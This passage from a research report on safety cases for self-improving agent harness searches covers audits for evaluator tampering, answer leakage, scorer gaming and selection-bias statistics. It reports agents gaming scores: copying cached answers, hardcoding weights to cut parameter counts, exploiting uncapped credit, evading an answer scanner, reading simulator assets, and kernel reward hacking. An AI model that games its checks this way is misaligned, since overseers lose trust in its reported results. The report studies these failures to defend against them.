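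The evaluation set had 1,765 samples for classification, in which the auditor judges lines already pointed out to it, and 1,801 for localization, in which it has to find the tampering within the whole change. Claude Opus 5 did best at classification, with 90.4% accuracy compared with 49.6% for random guessing. Localization was harder, and it is closer to what a gate would have to do. The eight models that Wang, Zhang and Shao tested without extra training found between 24.8% and 86.7% of the planted tampering. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most, but it also flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. Training a small model on the task raised its detection rate from 48.2% to 83.4%, but it then flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits.

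The real runs used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $7.90 for the localization test against $244 for Sol. Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. The table gives Luna's findings. ADAS searches over agent designs written as code. ScientistOne is an automated research system that edits its workspace but doesn't evolve its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent, on average | Harmless edits per iteration that would give the same share through false flags |
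|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Lineage not available | 29 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3 |

The last column tests whether Luna's mistakes could explain the shares. If an iteration contains *n* harmless edits, and Luna wrongly flags each one independently with probability 6.3%, the chance of at least one false flag is

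1 − (1 − 0.063)^*n*

For ten edits, that is about 48%. With 20 harmless edits in every iteration, false flags alone would produce the whole Hyperagents figure, so the shares can't be read as tampering rates unless the number of edits in a typical iteration is known. The ranking could also partly reflect how much code each system changes at a time.

At least some of the findings are probably real. The planted harmless edits imitate tampering, so Luna's error rate on ordinary edits is probably below 6.3%. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, and would presumably miss some real tampering too. Wang, Zhang and Shao had already identified real examples of tampering by hand, and used them to guide the model that planted the edits. They also inspected a sample of Luna's findings, but the main text doesn't report how many were correct. The audit is good evidence that tampering happens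 in these systems, but it isn't a reliable measure of how often.

In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings that entered the lineage in the first ten iterations were still there at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 iterations. Harmless edits also stay in a lineage, so a false flag would last just as long, and these counts are no more certain than the shares. Still, a gate that examines only the newest edit has one chance to catch each case, and whatever it misses becomes part of the incumbent that later edits start from. A periodic audit of the whole accepted harness would give the team another chance to catch what the gate missed.

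The location of the findings varied by system. Evaluation code accounted for 59% of the findings in Hyperagents. The largest group was recording in the Darwin Gödel Machine, at 30%, and execution in ADAS, at 42%. Zhang and colleagues kept the scoring fixed in Hyperagents, so some of the edits to evaluation code may have changed an agent's checks on itself without affecting the score that the search used. But the spread across systems suggests that protecting the scorer alone is not enough. An edit could leave the scorer intact and still change which tasks run, which results the harness saves, or which records the next proposer sees.

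A team should therefore move as much of this machinery as it can into the protected part, where a file comparison can detect any change. It would then need an auditor like Luna only for code that the search has a good reason to edit.

### Hiding the answers

Wahi's early test runs show how much an open read channel can distort a score. The agents had access to files, including results from earlier evaluations left in their workspace, and some agents found the expected answers there and repeated them. These runs scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, while the same agent design scored 68.1% with the old files removed and no tools available. The same thing happened on six sets of tests, where the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

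A mistake in the tests exposed the cheating. One case required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a fatal policy violation. No honest review would do that, but the runs with access to the answers passed it. Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately and calls them canaries. A perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone accepts the result. An agent could cheat and still fail the canaries by copying only some of the answers or ignoring implausible ones, so failing them is only weak evidence that the agent did not cheat.

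Removing the answers is more reliable than trying to catch agents that use them, but a proposer often has a good reason to see them. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, measure how well language models improve a harness. Their proposers can read the logs, scores and expected answers for 160 search tasks, because they need to work out why the harness failed. The controls are between the proposer and the model that takes the test:

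1. The proposer edits the harness and requests an evaluation, which uses up one of its 20 iterations.
2. The system freezes a snapshot of the harness, so that later edits cannot affect the evaluation.
3. The model taking the test receives a read-only copy of the harness, a clean workspace, and the task with its answers and scoring fields stripped out.
4. Fixed code outside both environments scores the output and returns the result to the proposer.
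5. When the search ends, the final harness is frozen and run on 448 withheld tasks. The proposer gets no results from these.

A proposer that has read the 160 expected answers could still write them into the harness. Huang and colleagues scan the code and transcripts for this, but the withheld tasks are the better defense because answers to the search tasks would not help solve them. Even with these controls, the best proposer, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the score on the withheld tasks from 29.7 to 46.3, though each experiment ran only once.

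Some tasks require web searches, so the team could not cut off internet access. Instead, a scanner checks the pages and files that reach the model for known benchmark answers, and a confirmed match sets the score for that attempt to zero. A model could evade the scanner by paraphrasing or encoding what it found, so Huang and colleagues had a language-model auditor read the full transcript of every run. The auditor found evasion attempts by one of the nine models, MiniMax M3, and the team set the affected scores to zero. A safety case based on the scanner alone would not have accounted for these attempts.

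Even a carefully isolated evaluator can leak information. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write control programs for robots and keep useful code for later tasks. A judge in a separate environment holds the test positions and the grading rules. It receives only the frozen program and ignores any success the program reports. Some agents still got around this isolation, for example by reading object shapes from the simulator's asset files. A team therefore has to hide anything from which an agent could work out the answer, including asset files, which are easy to overlook.

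### Limiting what scores give away

The search needs feedback, but detailed feedback of the kind that made Meta-Harness effective also helps a proposer learn what the scorer will accept.

In one of Wahi's searches, a language model judged the assistant's explanations by comparing them with a reference explanation. The proposer identified terms that made the judge more likely to pass an explanation, and had the assistant open every explanation with standard text containing them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without anyone changing the judge or leaking an answer, but the assistant was no better at finding problems in contracts.

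Ganesan describes four cases in which proposers gamed the scorer, usually within a single iteration. The proposers could see their scores and the task files, which normally included a local checker, but they could not write to the scorers or see the hidden data.

- One task was to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, and the scorer counted parameters. A proposer turned four weights into constants in the Python code, where the scorer did not count them, and reached "one parameter" in two and a half minutes. A stricter count gave five.
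- In a search for a quantum error-correcting code, the scorer gave partial credit for near misses. An unconfirmed larger code therefore outscored a confirmed smaller one.
- In a search for planets passing in front of stars, the scorer accepted dips in brightness of 500% to 1,200%. A star cannot lose more than 100% of its light, so these were glitches in the data.
- After Ganesan tightened the planet scorer, a proposer wrote in its notebook that there was extra credit in two categories without a cap. It submitted 240 events seen only once and 39 seen only twice.

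Of the 104 runs in these projects, 39 beat the design they started from. Eight of those 39, about a fifth, owed some or all of their gain to a flaw in the scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

A private score on hidden data would not have helped in every case. When a task has an exact checker and no hidden data, the Infinity Machine computes its private score by rerunning the same checker in a protected environment, so a loophole in the checker would raise both scores. Ganesan also recommends testing the scorer before the search begins by giving it known correct answers and deliberately wrong ones, and by having an independent reviewer try to break it.

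In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their notes before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading the notes takes little effort and is worth doing, though it works only while agents are open about what they are doing. Ganesan saw no attempts to read the hidden data, but did not search the transcripts systematically for any.

Returning less information also limits the channel. Wahi gives the proposer details of failures on the training cases but never on the held-out cases, for which the coordinating program records only an overall pass rate. On the largest set, which had 100 cases, one search raised the training score by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. This is some evidence of a real improvement, although the held-out part had only 19 cases. Wang, Li and colleagues divide the starting positions for each randomized robot task into three groups. The agent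 can practice freely on one group, gets scores from the judge on another during development, and is tested on the third only once, at the end.

A hidden test is less well protected when the gate uses it repeatedly. Each time the gate accepts or rejects a candidate because of its private score, the proposer can learn a little about the hidden data from the decision. One decision reveals at most one bit, but a search may get dozens of decisions. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a hidden audit reused across proposals needs its own argument that the results remain valid. A search can also overfit to the hidden tasks by chance, without learning to exploit the scorer. The safest arrangement is to keep one hidden set for the gate and another that nobody uses until the search has finished.

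Wahi also limits the judge's authority. A language model reviews each proposed edit, but simple mechanical checks can reject edits it has approved. These checks look for instructions that would send the assistant looking through files, too many added examples, and output in the wrong format. After an edit passes, the system measures its effect on the training cases and undoes it if the pass rate falls. These checks stopped or reversed 13 edits in roughly 50 iterations. They are harder to game than a judge's preferences because they leave less to interpretation, but the judge is still needed to assess whether an explanation is any good.

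### Evaluators that are wrong from the start

Separation is complicated by the need to change evaluators, which contain mistakes that write protection would preserve. In one Infinity Machine run, an agent both wrote the task and searched for the solution. The goal was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known design used 180. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a design with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The automatic checks all missed the mistake because they tested whether the scorer accepted valid designs and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better designs scored higher.

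Wrong answers in the test data can be worse, because the search will favor designs that reproduce them. One of Wahi's data pipelines labeled some contracts as compliant when they violated policy. The assistant correctly flagged a missing tax clause, and the scorer marked this as an error. The proposer then deleted the tax rules from the assistant's instructions, which improved the score but made the assistant worse at its job.

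A rule against ever changing the evaluator would keep its faults in place, and repairing them can make a large difference. *OpenComputer* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary software and uses programs to check their work. On 450 simple tasks, the checker disagreed with a reference evaluation 159 times, and the checker was at fault in 76 of those cases. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76, and agreement between the checker and human judges rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. In an example from *Verify by Doing* (2026), the original evaluator chose whichever of two outputs came second, while the revised version could tell them apart in either order.

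### Changing the evaluator safely

If the evaluator can change, a higher score may only mean that the test became easier. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term evaluator drift for changes in the criteria that judge updates, and distinguishes it from the distortion a fixed but biased evaluator can cause. Drift can reinforce existing bias if a team revises the evaluator using outputs the old version selected, since those outputs are likely to reflect that bias.

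Wahi had an extreme case while using a search to bring a code-quality judge's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, closer to human ratings. One proposed edit replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the scoring program could not read, and the program silently entered a 3 for every rating. Because human ratings clustered near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The search accepted the edit, which a person caught later.

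Mistakes can also spread when a system reuses what it has saved. Agents in SEAR keep code and written notes for later tasks, and Wang, Li and colleagues found that brittle code and wrong beliefs carried over along with useful material. If an agent saved a faulty check of its own work, that check could carry over too, and the agent would keep recording failures as successes. A team would need a separate judge, like the sealed one in SEAR, to notice the error.

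A team can check a revised evaluator by scoring a fixed set of designs with both the old and new versions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends adding a protected reference, such as human judgments that the search cannot change. Suppose the old version accepted designs A and B, and the new one accepts B and C. The team then only has to check A and C, where the versions disagree, against the reference. If the new version accepts more designs than the old one and the reference does not support the additions, the evaluator has become more lenient but no more accurate.

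Random variation can hide the effect of changing an evaluator. In *Trace Evolution Bench* (2026), one unchanged agent scored 20.0% in one round and 42.5% in the next. A team that had changed its evaluator between those rounds might have attributed all 22.5 points to that change. Scoring the same saved outputs with both versions of the evaluator avoids the variation that comes from running the agent again. If the evaluator is itself a language model, the team also needs to score those outputs several times with each version to measure how much its scores vary.

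Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, build evaluator changes into the search. Their system improves coding agents and the AI reviewers that grade their work, in the same editable code base. It divides the search into periods:

1. During a period, one frozen reviewer grades every coding agent.
2. The search also produces new reviewers, and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected.
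3. At the end of the period, a new reviewer replaces the current one only if it scores higher on those examples. A tie keeps the current reviewer.
4. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. It rescores earlier designs when it needs them, using their saved outputs.

Deleting the old scores matters because a design that the lenient reviewer graded would otherwise have an unfair advantage over one that its stricter successor graded. Iacob and colleagues also give a bound on how much worse a new reviewer can be. Let *Q* be a reviewer's true accuracy on the fixed examples, and suppose each estimate of *Q* is within *η* of the true value. If the search picks the reviewer with the highest estimate, then

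*Q*(new) ≥ *Q*(old) − 2*η*

If the estimates are accurate to within two percentage points, a replacement can be at most four points less accurate than the reviewer it replaced, because the estimate may be two points too high for the new reviewer and two points too low for the old one.

On a coding benchmark, the resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the agent from a search that kept its evaluation fixed. Requiring the evaluator to stay fixed may therefore reduce performance. But in that run, 83% of the accepted code edits changed components that the coding agent and the reviewer shared, so the two are not separate in any ordinary sense. Their separation depends on the reviewer staying frozen within each period, on the protected scoring code, and on the examples with known answers.

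The bound also applies only to those examples. A reviewer could be accurate on human-written code but too lenient on the code this search produces. In some experiments, Iacob and colleagues added outputs that the previous reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. That discourages leniency, but some of those outputs may have deserved acceptance. The system also uses the same fixed examples each time it replaces the reviewer, so a long search could gradually overfit to them.

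A revised evaluator can be more accurate on average because it judges writing better, yet be worse at noticing a missing permission check. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) addresses this by requiring a new evaluator to improve on the category of comparisons where performance is weakest, win more held-out comparisons than it loses against the current version, and decline by no more than a fixed tolerance in any category. For a safety case, the team would want separate categories for refusals, permissions and access, with little or no tolerance for a decline in any of them.

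All of these methods need some reference that the search cannot influence. If a team has a good set of human judgments, it can use them to approve changes to the evaluator during a search. Otherwise, it would do better to freeze the evaluator until the search ends, then fix any faults found and rescore the incumbent before starting again.

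## When a higher score is a real improvement

A candidate that scores higher than the incumbent may be no better, even if the search cannot alter its evaluator, the test answers stay hidden, and the scorer makes no mistakes. Its score depends partly on luck, such as which tasks the test contains and how a language model's random choices turn out in that run. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate therefore tends to keep a lucky one. To support the premise of real gain, a team has to show that luck can't explain the higher score and that the improvement extends beyond the tasks the search used.

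### The luck of the best candidate

Suppose *k* candidates are all equally good, with a true score of *μ*. The test gives each one a score of *μ* + *σZ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *Z* is a separate random draw from the standard normal distribution. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that one draw falls below *z*, the chance that all *k* draws fall below it is

Φ(*z*)^*k*

For 100 candidates, this reaches 50% at *z* = 2.46, so half the time the winner looks at least 2.46 standard deviations better than it is. The average is slightly higher (2.51) because a few very lucky scores pull it up. The average is 1.54 with 10 candidates and 3.24 with 1,000, so even a short search has almost half the bias of one 100 times longer.

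On a test of 200 pass-or-fail tasks, the score of a candidate that truly passes 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 points. The highest scorer among 100 such candidates would look about 8 points better than it is. HarnessFlow gained roughly that much on new tasks, but its result avoids this bias because the search had not used those tasks to pick the winner. A gain of the same size on a search's own tasks could be entirely luck.

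This calculation somewhat overstates the bias when every candidate takes the same test, because an easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers all their scores together. Running each candidate several times reduces only the noise from randomness in the runs. A candidate that happens to suit the tasks in the test will keep that advantage in every run.

In practice some candidates really are better than others. If their true scores also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation *τ*, then the share of the winner's lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

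*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

When real differences and noise are equally large, half of the lead is real, but when the real differences have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has one of 3.2 points, only about 9% of it is. Improvements usually get smaller as a search goes on, so a test that was good enough for the first few acceptances may mostly measure noise by the fiftieth candidate.

### Sizing a hidden test

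A fresh hidden test that the team uses once has no selection bias, but it still has to be large enough. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard bound. Take *k* candidates fixed before anyone looks at the test data, and *n* test items drawn at random from the tasks that matter. The chance that any candidate's measured score is wrong by more than *ε* is at most

2*k* exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

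The exponential comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results between 0 and 1 can stray from its true value. Multiplying by *k* adds up the chances of error for all the candidates. If the team wants the total to be at most *δ*, it needs

*n* ≥ ln(2*k*/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

For 100 candidates, an error of two percentage points and 95% confidence, this gives about 10,400 items. A single candidate would need about 4,600. Testing 100 candidates instead of one slightly more than doubles the number of items needed, while halving the permitted error quadruples it. At HarnessFlow's cost of around ten cents a task, running 100 candidates once on 10,400 tasks would cost about $104,000, not including the work of writing the tasks.

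The hidden tests in use are far smaller. Evo-Bench has 448 withheld tasks, enough to guarantee that a single candidate's measured score is within 6.4 points of its true score. HarnessFlow has 200, enough to guarantee a margin of 9.6 points.

These guarantees cover the worst case. A team can compare designs more precisely by running the old and new ones on the same tasks and looking only at the tasks where their results differ. If both designs pass about 70% of 1,000 tasks and differ on 10% of them, the noise in the comparison is about 1 percentage point. It would be about 2 points if each design had its own set of 1,000 tasks, and those sets would need to be roughly four times as large to bring the noise down to 1 point.

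### When each answer shapes the next proposal

The formula assumes that nobody chose the candidates using the test. A search breaks this assumption even if the proposer learns only whether the gate accepted each candidate. The first candidate cannot depend on the hidden data, but the second has two possible versions, one for each answer, and the third has four. Over 100 proposals, the number of candidates the search might end up testing is

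1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^99 = 2^100 − 1

Nobody knows in advance which of these will appear, but for a given proposer the whole set is fixed before the test begins. The formula therefore applies with *k* equal to 2^100, which raises the requirement to about 91,000 items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule that *b* bits of feedback allow at most 2^*b* histories. By the same reasoning, testing a proposer that sees each private score to three decimal places would require about 860,000 items.

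No harness search has a test like that, and it may not need one, because the bound holds even if the proposer deliberately tries to overfit. Blum and Hardt examined submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, and found little overfitting. However, when they simulated a contestant who was trying to bias the leaderboard, the leaderboard's accuracy fell rapidly as submissions increased. A proposer that reads every score and aims only to raise it is probably more like the simulated contestant than most Kaggle contestants were.

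### Reusing a hidden test

A team can make a hidden test last longer by releasing less information from it. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares a result on the open data with the same result on the hidden data. It only confirms the result if the two are close, and returns a value with random noise added if they are far apart. The noise limits how much any single test item can affect the answers, so a proposer cannot learn the quirks of individual items. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of overfitted results grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the limit on overfitted results as a weakness and offers an alternative for confirming a wider range of hypotheses.

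Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler and closer to what a gate does. It stores the best score released so far. If a new candidate beats that score by a set margin, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the proposer learns only that the candidate fell short. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.02 the Ladder can release only about 50 new scores, however many candidates the search tries. Its worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, compared with the square root of the number of submissions for Kaggle's usual leaderboard.

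For a search of only 100 candidates with a margin of 0.02, the Ladder's general guarantee would require more than the 91,000 items above, because it has to allow for dozens of released scores. Its advantage appears in much longer searches. In a short search, a team would do better to give yes-or-no answers and limit the number of yes answers. If the search stops after its seventh yes, the number of candidates it might test falls from 2^100 to about 17 billion. The required number of items depends on the logarithm of that number, so it falls to about 34,000.

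Running several searches at once against the same hidden test uses it up faster. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyzes a contestant who holds several accounts on one Ladder leaderboard, and finds that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten parallel searches that share a hidden test and pool what they learn would need a test about ten times as large for the same guarantee.

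### AIDE²: selecting on private scores

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, put hidden data at the center of a harness search. Their system, AIDE², rewrites a research agent, a program that repeatedly edits code to improve a numerical result. The team works at Weco AI, a company that sells such an agent. Each step of the search goes as follows:

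1. The proposer, Weco's own production agent running Claude Opus 4.7, reads the earlier agents and their grades, then rewrites the incumbent's code.
2. The rewritten agent, running Gemini 3 Flash, works on a fixed set of tasks in machine learning, combinatorial algorithms and harness design. It has a fixed budget in dollars for each task and sees only a public score.
3. The agent returns one solution for each task, and the system scores that solution on private data.
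4. The rewrite's grade is its average private score over all the tasks, each of which it attempts several times. The rewrite becomes the incumbent if its grade is the highest so far.

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites. Seven became the incumbent, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people developed over two years, scored 0.749. The starting agent was a pared-down version of an older Weco agent, so some of the rise may have come from restoring things the team had removed.

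The private scores changed what the search kept. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had a higher public score than the incumbent and failed only on the private grade. A search that used public scores would have preferred them. Some may have been good agents with bad luck on the private data, but probably not all of them were.

The agent doing the tasks never sees the private data, but the proposer reads every earlier agent's grade before writing the next agent, so the search can still favor agents that fit quirks of that data. The tasks also stay the same, so the search could produce an agent specialized for those tasks.

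Weco's agent remained the proposer throughout the main run, so the run was not recursive, despite the paper's title. Srikanth and colleagues tested a recursive version by making the incumbent from step 47 the proposer in three further searches of 50 steps each. These ended with an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three searches with Weco's agent as the proposer. The team calls this result inconclusive.

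### How much of the gain luck could explain

If all 100 agents in the main run were equally good, the best grade would still exceed the starting agent's by 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, on average. For luck to explain the whole gain of 0.075, that standard deviation would have to be about 0.030.

Srikanth and colleagues don't give the standard deviation, but they describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise. If the standard deviation is 0.007, luck would account for about 0.018, or a quarter of the gain, and if it is 0.015, for half. The lead over Weco's production agent is less secure because it is only 0.029. The luckiest of 100 agents that were only as good as Weco's would reach that lead if the standard deviation were about 0.012. Grading the starting agent, the final agent and Weco's agent another ten times each would mostly settle whether the gain and the lead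 are real, and would take less than a third as much grading as the 99 rewrites did.

The number of acceptances looks like evidence of steady progress, but it is weak evidence. When equally good candidates arrive one after another, the *i*th has a 1-in-*i* chance of having the best score so far. The expected number of acceptances among 99 rewrites is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Two further runs of the same protocol accepted two and four rewrites. With the seven from the main run, the average is 4.3, almost exactly what chance would produce if all candidates were equally good. A search that found no real improvements could therefore have produced a similar count. This does not show that the gains were luck, however, because the candidates were not equally good, and many of the rejected rewrites were clearly worse than the incumbent.

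The timing of acceptances in the main run is more persuasive. Lucky acceptances come mostly at the start, when there are few scores to beat. From step 25 on, luck alone would produce 1.4 acceptances on average, and the run had five. The chance of getting that many by luck is about 1%, although the cutoff at step 25 is arbitrary.

Part of the gain may also come from a change to the measurement. The held-out scoring script for one task crashed on all its test cases whenever any one failed. The final agent includes a small patch that prevents this, so it could get partial credit where earlier agents got none, without being better at research. Srikanth and colleagues present the patch as a repair rather than an exploit, which seems fair, but a team comparing the final agent with an earlier one should apply the patch to both.

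Requiring a minimum margin for acceptance would have protected the search against some of this luck, but it could also have discarded real improvements. The seven accepted rewrites gained 0.075 in total, so at most three of them can have gained more than 0.02 each. With a margin of 0.02, AIDE² would therefore have rejected at least four of the seven. Because it always edits the incumbent, it would have lost any small but real gains in the rejected rewrites.

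### AIDE² on outside benchmarks

The best evidence that the gain is real comes from four benchmarks that were not used in selection. ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench of Kaggle competitions, and FML-Bench of machine-learning research code. In the WeatherBench 2 task, agents improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of work the search did not include. The table gives each score with one standard error. The last two columns show the final agent's lead divided by the combined standard error. If this ratio is below about 2, the lead could easily be noise.

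| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent | Lead over starting agent, in standard errors | Lead over Weco's agent, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

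The final agent is almost certainly better than the starting agent. It clearly beats Weco's production agent on ALE-Bench and perhaps on WeatherBench 2, where each agent had only three runs. It is about level on the other two. The last two acceptances, at steps 63 and 85, are harder to justify. They raised the ALE-Bench score from 1713 to 1790, but the other three scores hardly moved, and two of them fell slightly.

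The gain also has a plausible explanation, which is that the final agent uses shorter prompts. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, and some runs ended because the history no longer fit. The final agent uses a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were 7 times smaller than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times smaller on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, which leaves more of the budget for further attempts. This should help on almost any long task. The full set of changes also helped with two stronger models on ALE-Bench, but on MLE-Bench the gain with Claude Fable 5 was within one standard error.

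These results support a claim about one design, but they are much weaker evidence about the search process, because Srikanth and colleagues report outside results only for agents from the main run, which also had the most acceptances. If they chose that run because it went best, selection bias applies to the choice of run too. A safety case for the process would need results from more than one run to show how often a new run produces an agent whose gains carry over to outside tasks.

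### The fall in reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the search had made the agents more likely to exploit a score. The agents wrote faster versions of kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The team then used the kernels to train real models. It counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half its speedup there.

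The rate over 38 combinations of kernel and model fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent. Weco's production agent had a rate of 39%. The search had not selected for a lower rate. One possible cause is an instruction in the final agent's prompts to prefer approaches that generalize, with a reminder that solutions face a private test, but the team did not identify which rewrites were responsible.

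The count fell from 21 combinations to 12, which would be a little over two standard errors if the combinations were independent. They probably aren't fully independent, since the same kernel can appear with several models. The final agent and Weco's differ by three combinations, which is well within the noise. Under this definition, an agent that never made a kernel more than 2% faster would also have a rate of zero, so the rate alone cannot distinguish an agent that hacks less from one that finds fewer speedups of any kind. The result is encouraging, and it counts against the worry that selecting on a score must make agents exploit scores more. But a safety case should not put much weight on it until somebody repeats it on more kernels and also reports the real speedups.

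### Harmony Harness: gains that shrank on new tasks

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) searched for harnesses that write code that works and resists attack. For each task, a set of tests checks that the code functions, and a working exploit checks that it is secure. The tasks came from SecRepoBench, which uses real C and C++ projects, and BaxBench, which requires complete web back ends. The team divided the tasks into three groups: one for the search, one with hidden tasks of familiar kinds, and one with hidden tasks of new kinds. Each group had 30 tasks on SecRepoBench and 28 on BaxBench. In SecRepoBench, the new kinds were crash types that did not appear in the search tasks.

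They compared their own method, Harmony Harness, with Meta-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which they ran from published code. The table gives the change in the percentage of secure solutions, relative to the original harness and averaged over three runs.

| Search method and goal | SecRepoBench: search tasks | Familiar kinds | New kinds | BaxBench: search tasks | Familiar kinds | New kinds |
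|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, function only | +3.3 | −6.7 | −3.4 | +3.6 | +3.6 | −7.1 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +13.3 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +17.9 | +10.7 | +3.6 |
| Meta-Harness, both | +16.6 | +3.3 | +3.3 | +14.3 | +7.1 | +3.6 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both | +20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +10.7 | 0.0 | +3.6 |
| Harmony Harness, both | +36.6 | +26.6 | +20.0 | +21.4 | +14.3 | +10.7 |

One task is worth more than three points here, so most of the individual figures are very uncertain, but the pattern across them is more reliable. In all ten comparisons, the gain was smaller on new kinds of task than on the search tasks. Much of the gain usually disappeared even on new tasks of familiar kinds, which suggests that the searches had fitted the particular tasks as well as the types of crash.

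Yu and colleagues inspected the harnesses and found that one design from the Darwin Gödel Machine was written as if every task involved a program reading past the end of its memory while decoding UTF-8 text. Another was written as if the bug were always a program writing past the end of its memory, and contained a sequence of fixes for that. The search kept these rules because they worked often enough on the search tasks, but they were useless for other bugs.

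In one extreme variant, the proposer could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any candidate that passed at least as many functional tests as before. This variant scored 100% for both function and security on the search tasks, but the code it wrote was not secure. The scoring files were protected throughout, so no tampering was involved.

Harmony Harness did better partly because it stores each edit in either a general part of the harness or a part for the current benchmark. One kind of edit only looks for benchmark-specific assumptions in the general part and removes or relocates them. When Yu and colleagues moved the SecRepoBench harness to BaxBench, using only the general part, 57.1% of its solutions were both functional and secure, compared with 42.9% for the original harness. The Meta-Harness design fell to 39.3% after the same move.

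How much of its gain Harmony Harness lost on new kinds of tasks depends on the measure. It kept only about half of its gain in security. From the search tasks to the new kinds, its gain in solutions that were both functional and secure stayed at 30.0 points on SecRepoBench but fell from 25.0 points to 10.7 on BaxBench.

### Why AIDE² kept its gains

The most obvious difference is the data used to select designs. AIDE² kept a rewrite only if it did better on private data. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the search selected designs on the same tasks whose failures the proposer had been reading, so a rule about UTF-8 could raise the score and be kept immediately.

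That can't be the whole explanation, because Harmony Harness also selected on its search tasks and still kept about half of its security gain. The private data in AIDE² also came from the same tasks as the public data, so it would not have stopped an agent from specializing in those tasks.

The variety of tasks probably mattered as much. AIDE² averaged its grade over three quite different fields, so a trick that worked in only one would raise the average little, while a better way to manage a long history would help in all three. A search on 30 security tasks with a few types of crash instead rewards tricks specific to those crashes. The two projects also improved different things. Shorter prompts save money on any task, but knowing how to fix one kind of memory error helps little with another.

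AIDE² may also have had an easier test. Three of its four outside benchmarks belonged to the same broad families as its search tasks, whereas the new crash types in SecRepoBench were meant to be unfamiliar. The AIDE² results also come from a single run, while Yu and colleagues averaged three runs.

Neither project changed the selection data while keeping everything else the same, so it is unclear how much each of these differences contributed. A direct test would run Meta-Harness on SecRepoBench twice, selecting once on the search tasks and once on a separate hidden group, and compare the winners on new types of crash. With 30 tasks in each group, even this test would probably miss a ten-point difference.

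## Whether safety evidence for one design covers the next

Suppose a team tests a coding agent and finds that it refuses to write malicious software and asks for approval before deleting files. A search then accepts an edit to the agent's harness because the edited agent completes more tasks. People will use the new design, which the team's safety tests didn't cover. Inheritance of evidence is the premise that a property shown for the old design also holds for the new one.

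It is often reasonable to assume that safety evidence for one design covers the next. For example, developers don't retest refusals after correcting a spelling mistake in a log message. But the assumption needs an argument about what changed, because small chances of breaking a safety property add up over a long series of designs. A team can support the assumption by proving that an edit preserves the property, testing the new design again, or limiting the edit so that it cannot affect the property.

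### Safety lost while scores improved

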